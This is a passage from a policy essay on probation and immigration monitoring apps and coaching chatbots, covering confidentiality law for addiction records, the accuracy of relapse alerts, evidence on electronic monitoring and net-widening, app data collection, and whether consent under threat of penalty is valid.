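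If the officer can read everything a man tells the chatbot, a good officer could see that he has relapsed, call him that morning and arrange help. But if the man knows the officer can read his messages, he may well write "quiet night" instead. The officer then gets reassuring entries from people whether or not they have relapsed, and the chatbot bases its coaching on a false account. Those who confess anyway may end up worse off than those who lie. If the man doesn't know the officer can read his messages, he may be candid, but he is giving evidence against himself without realizing it.

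The emergency-only design seems best for most treatment apps, as long as the alert goes to medical staff and the app explains the exception before the first conversation. Officers can already test for drug use without relying on a confession.

### US rules on addiction-treatment records

American law has long recognized this problem in addiction treatment. The main rules are 42 CFR Part 2, whose text as of the end of 2025 appears in eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (2025). Their stated aim is to keep treatment records from making people who seek treatment more vulnerable than people who don't.

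Where the protection applies, nobody may use a record against the patient in a criminal, civil or administrative case without the patient's consent or a special court order, and a subpoena alone is not enough. A "record" is any information about a patient that a covered program creates or receives, including emails and texts, so a clinic's chatbot logs would almost certainly count. The limits also bind people who receive the record from the clinic. A company that handles data for the clinic under the rules' service-provider exception must agree in writing to follow them and, if necessary, to resist improper demands in court.

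In a medical emergency, the clinic may tell medical personnel what they need to know if it can't get the patient's consent first. This exception doesn't cover probation officers, so it closely matches the emergency-only app described above.

Patients whom a court has sent to treatment have less control over what their clinic discloses. With the patient's written consent, the clinic can report to those who made treatment a condition of probation, parole or release, if they need the information to monitor the patient's progress. An ordinary patient can revoke consent at any time, except for disclosures already made in reliance on it, but a court-referred patient may have to wait until a date or event stated on the form, which can be as late as the final decision in the case. Recipients may use the reports only for their official duties in that case, but these presumably include reporting a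 violation.

The man could therefore have signed a form in January that lets his clinic tell his officer about a relapse in June, with no right to withdraw his consent in between. But the rules only allow the clinic to share this information; they don't require it. They also limit each disclosure to what its purpose requires. A clinic could reasonably report attendance and general progress and keep the conversations private, since an officer can monitor progress without a transcript.

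Counseling notes that a professional keeps separate from the rest of the record have extra protection. A clinic can't make treatment depend on a patient's consent to share them. But the definition covers notes by a human addiction or mental health professional about a counseling session, so a chatbot's automatic log of the same conversation probably would not qualify, even if it contained far more detail.

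Many supervision apps may fall outside the rules. The rules cover only programs that both provide addiction diagnosis, treatment or referral and hold themselves out as doing so. The program must also receive federal assistance, a broad category that includes Medicare participation and tax-exempt status. In an example from the eCFR, a federal court pays for someone's place in a private, for-profit program. The payment does not bring the patient's record under the rules, because the program itself must receive the assistance.

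A probation department that buys an app does not usually present itself as a treatment provider. The app's vendor might, but it could also describe the relapse exercises as support or accountability. CJTEC notes that some supervision apps also let treatment providers and drug-testing companies enter data. If a covered clinic sends in a record of a relapse, the restrictions still apply to that record. If the man reports the same relapse directly in the probation department's app, they probably don't apply, though he could hardly tell the difference from the screen.

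### How often would an alert be right?

An app can raise an alert when someone confesses to a relapse, but it can also infer one from a missed check-in, a change in sleep or a visit to a certain street. These inferences will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people on supervision relapse in a given week, and that the software catches 80% of the relapses and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good detector.

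| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapsed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Did not relapse | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the alerts (40 of 135) are right. Most are wrong because 19 times as many people didn't relapse as did, so even a small error rate among those who didn't produces many false alarms. If only 10 people had relapsed, the same software would give 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones.

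The alerts would still help the department find relapses. If it tested all 135 people flagged, it would expect to find 40, compared with about seven if it chose 135 people at random. But the other 95 would have to come in for a test they didn't need, and some might miss work. Because only about 30% of the alerts would be right, an alert could justify a friendly phone call but not a penalty.

The errors also add up over time. Someone who never relapses has a 10% chance of a false alert in any given week. If each week's errors are independent, that person has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.9^26) of at least one false alert in 26 weeks, and would receive two or three on average.

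In practice, the errors probably wouldn't be independent. The software might flag a man every week because he works nights, and never flag someone with regular hours. Fewer people would get a false alert than if the errors were independent, but the man on nights could build up a long record of them. An officer might take the repetition as confirmation, even though every alert came from the same mistake.

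If the software wrongly flagged only 1% of people who hadn't relapsed, about 80% of its alerts would be right, and the chance of a false alert in six months would fall to 23%. Vendors should therefore publish their false-positive rate, along with the share of relapses their software catches.

The alerts would become less accurate if the software relied partly on what people write and they became more guarded once they knew who reads it. If it then caught only 40% of relapses and wrongly flagged as many people as before, it would produce 20 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about 17% of alerts would be right.

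### What staff do with an alert

With the original numbers, an officer with 50 clients would get about seven alerts a week, and two would be right. The officer has to work out which two, often with little time. Lyn Adamson writes in her editorial for the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026) that probation union members in England and Wales recently voted for strike action over pay and workloads.

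In the same December issue, Stephanie Fleming and Janna Broaddus's article "Alert Reviewed. No Action" covers how automated systems shape officers' decisions. They argue that records should capture the reasoning behind a decision as well as its outcome. The words in their title could mean that an officer called the client and learned that he had worked a double shift, or that an officer cleared 30 alerts in ten minutes before going home.

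If the client later commits a serious offense, an inquiry could not use the record to tell these officers apart, and both might look negligent. This gives officers a reason to act on alerts they believe are false. In the same issue, Kelly Grehan asks whether media coverage of serious offenses by people on probation already makes officers more defensive. Reporting a violation may feel safer for the officer than writing "no action," but it is much riskier for the client.

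A short explanation would protect both of them. An officer can write "Called him, double shift at the warehouse, sounded well" in a few seconds. The note also gives the next officer a reason to doubt the software when it flags the man's next night shift.

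## Do monitoring apps replace custody or extend it?

For the man on probation, an app that sometimes flags his night shifts is probably better than jail, but if he would otherwise be at home with a monthly appointment, it mainly gives his officer more ways to find fault with him. Agencies and vendors tend to compare electronic monitoring with jail, while critics tend to compare it with ordinary release. Much of their disagreement comes from this difference, because courts use the same devices both on people who would otherwise have been locked up and on people who wouldn't.

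Electronic monitoring uses a device to track someone's location or behavior. The device is often an ankle monitor, but agencies increasingly use phones. The best research is still on ankle monitors.

### The e-carceration critique

In *No More Shackles*, Kilgore, Sanders and Hayes define e-carceration as "the deprivation of liberty by technological means" and call for an end to electronic monitoring of people on parole. Nearly all of this monitoring comes with house arrest, so the person can't leave home without permission, much as a prisoner can't leave a cell. Johnny Page, who spent 23 years in Illinois prisons and then 90 days on a monitor, said he no longer had to fight for the shower or the telephone, "but you're still in jail."

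The report describes how a concrete warehouse can block the monitor's signal, so a man has to keep leaving his work to go outside and find it. A parent with a sick child may have to choose between waiting for permission and risking prison by driving to the hospital. More than 20 states treat removing or tampering with a monitor as escape. In Georgia this can bring up to five years in prison, yet time on the monitor doesn't count toward a sentence. Kilgore and colleagues reasonably ask how someone can escape from something that isn't incarceration.

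The argument that monitoring apps extend custody rather than replace it is strongest for parole. Parolees are leaving prison anyway, so a monitor adds to the cost of supervising them without freeing a prison cell. The exception would be someone a parole board releases only because a monitor is available.

*From Decarceration to E-carceration*, by the legal scholar Chaz Arnett, extends the critique to people awaiting trial or serving sentences in the community. Arnett argues that monitors "sever and tether" people, cutting them off from work and family while tying them to a system with no interest in their rehabilitation. People under close surveillance may also start to avoid institutions they need to rebuild their lives. Arnett is suspicious of "carceral humanism," the rebranding of corrections as caring while it stays punitive. This criticism would easily apply to a friendly chatbot that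 reports to a probation officer.

Agencies have typically used ankle monitors on people they considered high risk, but Owens and colleagues note that companies now market smartphone apps as a cheap way to monitor low-risk people too. Some critics fear that these companies will ally with politicians who dislike the probation service and would gladly take low-risk people off formal probation, then have them monitored through an app with fewer legal safeguards.

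### The case for the apps

The American Probation and Parole Association's *Leveraging the Power of Smartphone Applications to Enhance Community Supervision* (2020) begins with a funding shortage. About 69% of Americans under correctional control are supervised in the community, but probation and parole get only 12% of corrections spending. Besides providing the usual reminders and rewards, an app can let clients report from home instead of traveling to the office.

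Some clients agree. Of the 257 app reviews that Owens and colleagues read, 75 were positive, many because the app made communication easier or meant fewer trips to the office. One reviewer found the app far more livable than an ankle bracelet, though someone else would have chosen the ankle monitor "ANY DAY." Another reviewer called their app horrible but thought it was better than prison.

The association warns agencies not to over-supervise low-risk clients and give them new opportunities to fail, so it shares at least one of the critics' concerns. But it also suggests that officers use the phone's camera to tour a client's home, including the drawers, cabinets and refrigerator. Because a remote tour saves the drive, an officer can easily inspect the same home much more often.

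Uptrust, the app without location tracking, is the best example of how an app can help without watching anyone. It requested none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, and its website listed 104 state and local agencies that had used it. There is reasonable evidence that reminders reduce missed appointments, and an agency can send them without knowing where its clients are.

### Who would have gone to jail?

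Net-widening means extending control to people the authorities would otherwise have left alone or supervised less. To measure it, researchers have to work out what would have happened to the same people without the device.

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, is an unusually good test case. In 2013, when the county's jail was overcrowded, judges gained the option of letting defendants go home before trial without paying, but under house arrest with an ankle monitor. This appealed to judges because it relieved the jail while leaving the sheriff responsible if anything went wrong. Over the next two and a half years, they used it in 29% of bonds.

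In Arnold Ventures' *Analyzing the Effects of Electronic Pretrial Monitoring*, the economist Roman Rivera estimates that about half of the people on monitors would have gone to jail without them, and the other half would have gone free. This is clear evidence of net-widening, but also evidence that monitors kept many people out of jail.

Rivera puts the cost at about $15 a day for monitoring and $150 for jail, over a case lasting 100 days. If 50 of 100 people on monitors would otherwise have been jailed, the county saves $675,000 on them. It spends $75,000 monitoring the other 50, who would otherwise have gone free, so even with this net-widening it saves $600,000 overall. The short-run savings are much smaller, because a jail with one fewer prisoner still needs its guards and heating. Rivera estimates that the county then saves only around $30 a day for each person kept out of jail. After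 the cost of their monitoring, that comes to $75,000 for the first 50 people, and the program breaks even.

### What monitoring did to defendants in Cook County

In *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, Rivera (2022) also measured how monitoring affected defendants. One judge handled all the cases in the central bond court on any given day, the judges worked irregular schedules, and some ordered monitoring much more often than others. Similar defendants could therefore get different treatment depending on the day they came to court, much as they would in a randomized trial. The main analysis covers about 51,000 felony cases, almost all from 2013 to 2015.

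| Outcome | Monitoring instead of release | Monitoring instead of jail |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a court date | 5.5 points lower | 7 points higher |
| New case before the first one ended | 7.1 points higher | 16 points higher |
| New charge for a bond violation or escape | 4 points higher | Higher |
| Sentenced to incarceration | No clear difference | 4.9 points lower |

Monitored defendants were expected to miss more court dates and have more new cases than jailed defendants, who have little chance to do either. Most of the additional crime was minor, and it probably cost society less than jailing the defendants would have. Rivera concludes that monitoring is likely an adequate substitute for pretrial detention.

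The case for monitoring is much weaker when the alternative is release. People on monitors missed fewer court dates, but Rivera points out that the monitor may have worked only as a reminder, which a text message could provide more cheaply and with far less coercion. People on monitors also had more new cases. Some of the increase may come from better detection rather than more crime, since the sheriff was watching them and could search their homes without a warrant. But of their new cases that included a violation charge, 55% contained no other charge, so in those cases the authorities were prosecuting people only for breaking the rules of their release.

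A second analysis, covering a wider range of defendants, found slightly fewer minor charges under monitoring than under release. Like the first, it found that monitoring reduced missed court dates and increased violation charges. Even on very generous assumptions, the benefit from the crime that monitoring prevented was less than $10,000 per defendant, and may have been zero.

The results also depend on who gets a monitor. In the *Supplemental Appendix* (2025) to a later version of the study, Rivera reports that monitoring looks worse compared with both jail and release when the sample includes people accused of misdemeanors. The analysis doesn't adjust for other differences between these people and those accused of felonies. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about phone apps, which companies promote for low-risk people.

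Violations have also been a problem in Los Angeles, where 95% of the people who failed pretrial monitoring went back to jail for a technical violation, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Not an alternative*. This suggests that people rarely failed because of new crimes, though it doesn't show what share of everyone monitored failed.

### Results from England and Australia

Results from England and Wales are more favorable to monitoring. *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring* (Brunton-Smith, 2025) compared people serving community sentences with a curfew and an ankle tag between 2014 and 2018 with similar people whose sentences did not include a tag. The tag showed whether the wearer was at home.

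Courts reconvicted 17% of tagged people on community orders for offenses in the first 83 days, the typical length of tagging, compared with 22% of untagged people. Over the whole order, the figures were 24% and 31%. In the year after the order ended, they were 39% and 38%, so tagging seems to have worked mostly during the sentence. The long-term result was slightly better for suspended sentences, with reconviction rates in the year afterward of 30% with a tag and 33% without.

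These groups were matched on their records rather than assigned at random. A court may decide against a tag if someone else in the home won't cooperate, so tagged people may have had more stable homes than their records showed. The follow-up may slightly understate the tag's lasting benefit, because more of the comparison group had already reoffended and some were probably in prison, where they had less opportunity to reoffend.

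Unlike in Cook County, people on tags in England got fewer warning letters and were less likely to breach their sentences. The comparison groups help explain the difference. Chicago defendants on ordinary release had no house arrest to violate, so monitoring added a new set of rules. The English comparison group was also serving sentences with requirements they could break, and someone with only a curfew may even have had fewer appointments to miss.

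Electronic monitoring looks best when compared with prison. In *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?*, Williams and Weatherburn (2022) used differences in how judges sentenced people for nonviolent offenses in New South Wales, Australia. Compared with prison, monitoring reduced the probability of reoffending by 22 percentage points after five years and 11 points after ten. Some of that benefit may come from avoiding the damage prison does to people's jobs and families, so we can't conclude that monitoring would help someone who was never going to prison.

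Kilgore and colleagues wrote before these studies and cite a review that found no significant effect on reoffending overall. They also dismiss a Florida study of more than 270,000 people in which monitoring cut reoffending by 31%. They object that the researchers controlled for 122 variables, but that isn't a flaw in itself with a sample that large. Their better objection is that parole officers have a lot of discretion over whom they report, so a change in officers' reporting habits could look like a change in the behavior of the people they supervise.

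The newer evidence suggests that monitoring can work, but it gives much less support to monitoring people who would otherwise be free. None of these studies tested a phone app.

### Who pays, and who gets monitored

Critics also object that monitoring shifts costs from the state to the person and their family. Kilgore and colleagues describe relatives who pay for food and travel because a monitored person can't find work, or who have to install a landline. Apps avoid some of these costs but add others. The American Probation and Parole Association notes that an app on a client's own phone relies on the client's data plan and may stop working when the data runs out. A person who can't afford more data could then miss a check-in.

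Agencies could fix much of this by paying for the service. Fees for pretrial monitoring were uncommon in Cook County during Rivera's study, so monitoring does not require charging people.

Racial disparity is harder to assess. Arnett argues that monitoring could carry the inequalities of mass incarceration into people's homes, but describes the evidence that monitored people are overwhelmingly Black, Brown and poor as anecdotal. Virani's *Pretrial Electronic Monitoring in Los Angeles County* has firmer data showing that most people on monitors there were Black or Latino. In Cook County, Black defendants were more likely than others to receive the stricter options, though this raw difference may partly reflect their charges and records. Whether monitors make inequality worse depends on who would otherwise have been in jail. The disparity in custody could shrink if monitors replace jail for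 Black defendants, but they may end up under more surveillance if monitors replace release.

Facial recognition in these apps could add another disparity. Owens and colleagues cite research that found higher error rates on darker skin, which could mean more failed check-ins for Black clients, but they did not measure whether this happened.

### What the apps collect

The same study is the most detailed public examination of supervision apps. The researchers inspected the code of 16 Android apps and recorded the data the apps sent, but they could not get past the login screens or test the apps as an officer and client would use them.

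Fifteen of the apps requested access to precise location, 13 to the camera and 12 to the microphone. These requests make sense for an app that checks a person's identity and location. Two apps also requested the contact list, which, combined with permission to read the phone's state, could let a supervisor see whom a client talks to and how often. An app may not collect everything its permissions allow.

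Fourteen apps contained trackers, which are outside companies' software that collects data about users. Most came from Google, and some had ordinary uses such as reporting crashes. The worst case was Sprokit, whose website promised "No tracking" and said the company tried to prevent e-carceration. But the app requested the most dangerous permissions of any app and sent Facebook data every five minutes, including readings from the phone's motion sensor. It also appeared to contain code for showing advertisements. EFF, a digital rights group, said that if Sprokit was really doing this, it was an appalling way to make money from a captive audience. The app had few downloads and had left Google's store by early 2022.

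An app can leak sensitive information without tracking location. Even Uptrust sent Facebook a notice that someone had installed it, along with an advertising identifier. This may have been a default setting in third-party software the developers used, but it could still reveal to Facebook that a person is under supervision.

Only nine of the 16 apps had a privacy policy that clearly covered them. Eight of those policies allowed the company to share data with police, courts or supervisors, sometimes without a warrant, and seven mentioned marketing. One company kept facial recognition data for up to seven years after a person left the program.

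Of the 165 negative reviews, 104 mentioned a malfunction, such as a failed check-in or an alert that never arrived. In 23 reviews, people feared that a malfunction would put them in violation of their supervision terms. One reviewer said that their probation officer had threatened to seek an arrest warrant over check-ins for which the phone gave no alert. Another, more than a year into a drug court program, wrote that "this is my sobriety and freedom that's at stake" and begged the developers to fix the app or take it down.

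People with bad experiences are more likely to write reviews, so these numbers don't show how often the apps fail. The study is also five years old, and the developers may have fixed some of the problems. But an officer should at least ask whether the app was working before treating a missed check-in as disobedience.

### Immigration supervision

The United States has no accurate count of people on supervision apps. *People on Electronic Monitoring* (Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler, 2024) estimated that 254,700 adults were on some form of electronic monitoring in 2021. The best recent figures on apps come from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which monitors people, many with no criminal conviction, while their immigration cases continue.

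ICE's app, SmartLINK, checks people's faces, voices and locations. EFF reports that just over 12,000 people were using it in 2018. By December 2022 there were nearly 300,000, but the number had fallen below 160,000 by March 2024, according to TRAC, a data research center at Syracuse University. Kohno and Roesner (2026) put it at around 160,000 in March 2025.

ICE's monitoring program did not prevent a large increase in detention. Documented (2025), a New York immigration news site, reports that the whole program had about 179,000 people in late 2024 and 182,617 in August 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of people in detention rose from about 37,000 to 60,000. If monitoring were replacing detention, one might expect detention to fall, or at least not to rise, as monitoring grew. However, a change of government explains much of the rise, and detention might have grown even faster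 without monitoring.

Most people in immigration proceedings remain free without a monitor. ICE was monitoring about 2.4% of the roughly 7.6 million people on its list of non-detained cases. Some of those monitored might well have been detained otherwise, but we can't assume this of everyone with the app. *ICE Is Putting Ankle Monitors on People Who Show Up* (Morrissey, 2025) reports that monitoring lasts more than 700 days on average, though TRAC, which supplied the figure, warns that ICE's data may contain errors.

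Since 2025, ICE has moved toward stricter devices. In a June 2025 internal memo, it instructed officers to put ankle monitors on anyone enrolled in the program, according to Medill on the Hill. *ICE increasing use of ankle monitors for non-detained migrants, new data shows* (Sanchez, 2025) reports that 29,089 people had them by September. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in June 2026 allege that the number has nearly tripled since ICE announced the change internally, while total enrollment has stayed about the same (complaint summarized by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project). In this case, the agency is mainly tightening its control over people it already monitors.

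GEO Group owns the company behind SmartLINK. Terpstra (2026) reports in *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* that the move from the cheap app to ankle monitors brings significant revenue to GEO, the largest private operator of ICE detention centers. GEO can therefore profit whether ICE detains people or monitors them at home, and it earns more when the monitoring is stricter.

For some people, switching from an ankle monitor to an app makes little difference. The Nation quotes a Honduran immigrant who was moved from an ankle monitor to the SmartLINK app and said, "It's as if I still had it on."

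### Which objections apply to a coaching chatbot?

A chatbot that only talks doesn't set forbidden zones, rely on a satellite signal or confine anyone to their home, so calling it incarceration would be an exaggeration. The worst practical problems described in *No More Shackles* come from location tracking and house arrest, and a coaching app can leave both out.

Net-widening may be a bigger risk for chatbots than for ankle monitors. A chatbot is cheap and sounds helpful, so an agency might give it to everyone on its caseload. A judge is also unlikely to keep a dangerous person out of jail just because they have agreed to talk to a chatbot. In most cases, the alternative to the chatbot is ordinary supervision rather than jail, so it is justified only if it helps people more than the reminders and appointments they would have had anyway.

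Whether a chatbot leads to technical violations depends on the rules for its use. If using it is voluntary and no officer sees the messages, someone under supervision can ignore it without breaking a condition. If the agency requires a daily conversation, missing one because he fell asleep early can count as a violation. If software searches his messages for signs of relapse, it may misread a joke and raise a false alarm, just as a tracker may when it misreads a location.

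Reuse of data is probably a more serious concern with chatbots than with GPS tracking. A GPS record might show that a man visited his brother, but a conversation could reveal that the brother sells drugs and that the man is tempted to buy some. An agency that collected this information to help him could later use it against either of them.

An agency can reduce the risk of net-widening by removing an obligation whenever it adds an app. It might drop one office visit a month for people who use the chatbot, provided they can choose the visit instead. Otherwise, the app adds a daily conversation to the conditions a person on probation already has to meet.

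## Can someone consent when refusing carries a penalty?

An agency that lets people choose between an app and an office visit gives them a real choice. Other agencies require people to agree to their terms. People who get an ankle monitor in San Francisco must sign a form listing 23 rules. In Pima County, Arizona, people on probation must agree to let the department monitor their social media accounts, and must give their officers the passwords. The law professor Kate Weisburd describes both agreements in *Criminal Procedure Without Consent* (2025).

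The person's signature is supposed to show consent, but refusing can mean jail, a longer hospital stay or the loss of take-home methadone. Constrained consent is agreement given when the institution attaches a penalty or loss to refusal. It sometimes deserves to be taken seriously, but in other cases the signature only shows that the person followed an order.

### What valid consent requires

Consent usually counts as valid if the person has the relevant information, has the capacity to use it and decides voluntarily. For a supervision app, the information would include who reads the messages, what triggers an alert and what happens to someone who stops using it.

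Capacity means being able to understand and weigh that information. It depends on the decision and can change within days. The man in England whose doctors banned ChatGPT, for example, regained capacity as he recovered. Someone in opioid withdrawal at a courthouse may sign an agreement just to get home, so an agency should review it with them again a week later.

Telling people that they may refuse is necessary but often changes little. New York police must tell people this before a consent search. In 2023 they asked 8,030 people, and 92% of both Black and White people agreed, according to Weisburd. In two North Carolina cities, consent searches fell by more than 75% after police started using written forms, though officers may have asked less often.

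Voluntariness is the hardest of the three to judge, because pressure alone doesn't make a choice involuntary. A patient who will die without an operation has no good alternative, but we don't usually say the surgeon coerced them.

### Threats, offers and baselines

In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer distinguished threats from offers. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than some baseline, and an offer if it would not. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint is making a threat, because the victim's baseline includes both keeping the wallet and staying alive. A surgeon who proposes a lifesaving operation is making an offer, because the patient was already dying.

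The baseline is harder to find in a courtroom. *Illegitimate Choices* (Slobogin and Weisburd, 2024) describes a hypothetical defendant charged with kidnapping, which carries up to 20 years but typically brings 10 after a trial. The prosecutor proposes 12 years in return for a guilty plea. This is an offer if the baseline is the maximum sentence, but a threat if the baseline is the typical one.

Wertheimer argued for judging coercion against a "moralized baseline," roughly what the person is entitled to expect. On this view, we can't decide whether a proposal is coercive until we have decided how the institution ought to treat people who refuse it. Wertheimer later wrote that the word "coercive" matters little, and that the crucial questions are whether to prohibit such agreements and whether to enforce them. Looking for the baseline is still useful, because it forces the institution to spell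 out what it would be entitled to do if the person refused.

### A ladder of pressures

In 2008, the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked the pressures that clinicians put on reluctant patients, and a chatbot could apply all of them. Their account of threats builds on Wertheimer's theory, as Khalid and Brendel (2024) explain in *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment*.

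| Pressure | What it involves | What a chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Giving reasons | Explain how buprenorphine reduces cravings |
| Interpersonal leverage | Making warmth or approval depend on what the person does | Tell the user it will be sad if they skip their group meeting |
| Inducement | Promising something extra for agreeing | Give points toward a gift card for attending |
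| Threat | Proposing to leave the person worse off than the baseline if they refuse | Warn that it will report a skipped conversation as a violation |
| Compulsion | Overriding a refusal by law | Deliver sessions that a court has ordered |

Szmukler and Appelbaum hold that stronger pressures need stronger justification, according to Bioethics Today's *Context Matters*. Ranking pressures this way assumes that persuasion means giving honest reasons, since influence that bypasses reasoning raises separate problems.

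Interpersonal leverage works differently when a chatbot applies it. A nurse who says she is disappointed probably is, and she can speak to only so many patients a day. A chatbot may express disappointment because of a line in its system prompt, and an agency can send that message to everyone on the caseload. For a lonely person whose main company is the chatbot, this could create more pressure than the offer of a gift card.

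An institution can also easily disguise a threat as an inducement. The plan for the Shanghai trial offered app users 50 yuan toward their mobile data and a chance to keep the smartphone, which Wang and colleagues described as motivation to comply with the protocol. That was an inducement, since nobody was entitled to a phone. But if a probation department doubled everyone's office visits and then excused app users from the extra ones, the app users would be no better off than before, and anyone who refused the app would be worse off.

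Warnings can be ambiguous too. A chatbot that reminds a man he could be arrested for missing court gives him useful information. But if it says that his officer "may have to" report a missed check-in, the agency is presenting its own intentions as a necessity, when the officer often has a choice.

Hempeler and colleagues (2023), in *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive*, object that the ladder pays too little attention to context and to the imbalance of power in psychiatry. The legal scholar Bruce Winick wrote that much coercion "occurs in the shadow of the law." A doctor on a locked ward might cheerfully ask whether a patient would like to try an app, but if the same doctor decides when the patient goes home, the patient may think that going home depends on saying yes.

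This objection seems right, but taken far enough, it would imply that every suggestion on a ward is coercive and that patients can never validly accept anything. A ward can reduce the problem by having someone with no say over discharge offer the app, and by promising in writing that refusing won't count against the patient.

Clinicians don't always agree on what counts as coercion. For *Persuasion or coercion?* (2022), researchers presented examples of these pressures to 227 mental health professionals in nine countries. One nurse said persuasion didn't belong on the list because patients are better off getting information from staff. Earlier research in ten countries, summarized in *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry*, found that professionals disapprove of informal coercion in theory but often use it. A developer who trains a chatbot on how clinicians talk to patients may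 therefore teach it to pressure them too.

### An app or 60 days in jail

Suppose a woman on probation has missed three appointments. The judge tells her she can either agree to use an app with a chatbot and location tracking or serve 60 days in jail, and she chooses the app.

The legal baseline is what the court could lawfully have done. If it could have jailed her for 60 days, proposing the app instead is an offer, because it spares her a lawful penalty. If the law allows only 30 days, the same proposal is a threat. This baseline is the easiest to apply, but it lets a legislature turn threats into offers by raising the maximum penalty.

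The moral baseline is what she could fairly expect. If she missed the appointments because her child was in the hospital, 60 days would be a gross overreaction, and the proposal would be a threat even if the law allows that penalty. If she had also driven drunk again, 60 days might be fair, and the app would be an offer. People will disagree about many cases in between.

The remaining baseline is what would have happened anyway. Suppose the court usually jails 10 out of 100 people with violations like hers and leaves the other 90 on ordinary supervision. Before the judge's proposal, she had about a 10% chance of going to jail. Now she is certain to go if she refuses, so the proposal is a threat. If the court usually jailed 90 out of 100, the proposal would probably be an offer.

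She is unlikely to know these numbers, and the judge may not either. Rivera estimated that about half of the people on ankle monitors in Cook County would otherwise have gone to jail. A judge who gave all of them the same choice would have been making an offer to that half and a threat to the rest, without knowing who was in which group.

Now suppose that if she refuses the app, she stays on ordinary supervision, with the same monthly appointments as before. The proposal is an offer under the legal baseline and under the baseline of what would have happened anyway. It is also an offer under the moral baseline, unless her ordinary supervision was already unfair. She can decide based on whether the app would help her. But refusing still carries a penalty if her officer writes "declined support" in her file and later cites it in a violation report.

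The baselines conflict most when a court will jail someone for refusing the app but would have left her on ordinary supervision if the app didn't exist. The law may allow this, and if it does, the court's proposal counts as an offer under the legal baseline. It is better described as a threat, because all she gains by accepting is avoiding a penalty for refusing.

Even if the proposal is a genuine offer, it bundles location tracking with a chatbot. The tracking might reassure the judge that she is safe to release, but it is hard to see how the chatbot would. If the court would not jail her for lacking a chatbot, she should be able to accept the tracking and refuse the chatbot.

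### Weisburd's argument against relying on consent

American courts often uphold surveillance of people on supervision on the grounds that they chose it over prison. In *Punitive Surveillance* (2022), Weisburd argues that consent can't justify this surveillance. Weisburd examined almost 250 state and local monitoring policies and found that they limit basic rights such as speech, movement and assembly. A person might reasonably give up some of these rights to avoid prison. But someone who was never going to prison gets nothing in return, so Weisburd would stop courts from asking such people to consent to monitoring.

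Weisburd also objects that consent shifts responsibility from the court to the person who signs. Judges don't ask anyone to consent to prison, so they don't need consent for an ankle monitor either. Weisburd argues that they should impose only conditions that would be constitutional without consent.

Slobogin and Weisburd add a strict test for those conditions. Monitoring would be acceptable only for someone who would otherwise be locked up to protect the public, and only if nothing less intrusive would work. Most courts require only that a condition be reasonably related to rehabilitation or public safety, and almost any coaching chatbot would meet that standard.

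The main reply is that removing the option can leave people worse off. If the judge can't offer the woman an app, she might go to jail instead. Weisburd accepts that people in prison may want the chance to leave early with an ankle monitor. Defenders of the current practice also argue that if the government may lawfully jail someone, it may impose a milder restriction.

Slobogin and Weisburd respond with an example from Orange County, California, where prosecutors have dropped minor charges against people who gave a DNA sample for a database. If prosecutors will drop a case in exchange for something unrelated to it, they evidently don't think the prosecution is necessary. Likewise, a judge who would let the woman go home with a chatbot can hardly believe that public safety requires her to be in jail. This argument is strong for the chatbot but weaker for location tracking, which might make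 it safer to release her.

Weisburd goes too far in saying there is no empirical proof that monitoring spares people a harsher outcome. Rivera's study is good evidence that monitoring often did so in Cook County, although the study also supports Weisburd's concern about people who would have gone free without it.

Dropping consent might also change less than Weisburd hopes, because courts could impose the same conditions without it and uphold them as reasonable, a concern Weisburd acknowledges. The woman would then be ordered to use the app and couldn't decline. But the court would have to defend the order, and nobody could answer her appeal by pointing to her signature. The court should probably decide first which conditions it can justify, and then let her choose among them.

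### What is known about pressure and compulsion

Pressure was common in psychiatric care long before chatbots. Monahan and colleagues (2005) interviewed about 1,000 outpatients of public mental health services in five American cities. Between 44% and 59% in each city had experienced at least one kind of leverage, such as having their housing, money or a lighter criminal sentence depend on treatment. Housing was the most common kind, experienced by 23% to 40% of patients in each city.

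How coerced patients feel doesn't always match what staff have done. *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment* (2016) explains that this feeling also depends on openness, fairness, trust and the relationship with the clinician. *Measurement of perceived pressures in psychiatry* (2024) reports that feeling coerced is associated with dropping out of care and worse relationships with staff. These associations don't show that coercion is the cause, because staff may put more pressure on patients who are already unhappy with their care.

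A patient and courteous chatbot might make a compulsory program feel less coercive, which would be of some benefit. But it would not make anyone freer to leave, so an agency can't use high satisfaction scores as proof of consent.

People who aren't under pressure tend to underestimate it. Weisburd describes an experiment in which the psychologists Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns asked 103 people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over, and 100 did. When the researchers asked another 194 people whether they would agree to such a request, most said no. Nobody in the laboratory faced a penalty for refusing, so the only pressure was the request itself. Some of the 100 may not have minded, but the result is a reason to doubt anyone who isn't under pressure, reads an app agreement, and concludes that a person who objected would have said so.

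The evidence for compulsory addiction treatment is poor, which weakens the argument that good results can justify compulsion even when consent is doubtful. Werb and colleagues (2016) found only nine studies that qualified for their review, *The effectiveness of compulsory drug treatment*. Two found benefits, two found that people committed more crime afterward, three found no significant difference from other approaches, and two were inconclusive. The programs ranged from detention centers to outpatient groups, so the review provides little evidence about any one kind.

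Results are better for drug courts, where defendants usually agree to treatment under the threat of ordinary prosecution. Mitchell and colleagues (2012) pooled 92 evaluations of adult drug courts and estimated that the courts cut reoffending from about 50% to 38%. Most of these studies weren't randomized, and people who agree to a drug court may be more motivated than those who don't. Still, a program can evidently help people whose consent was constrained.

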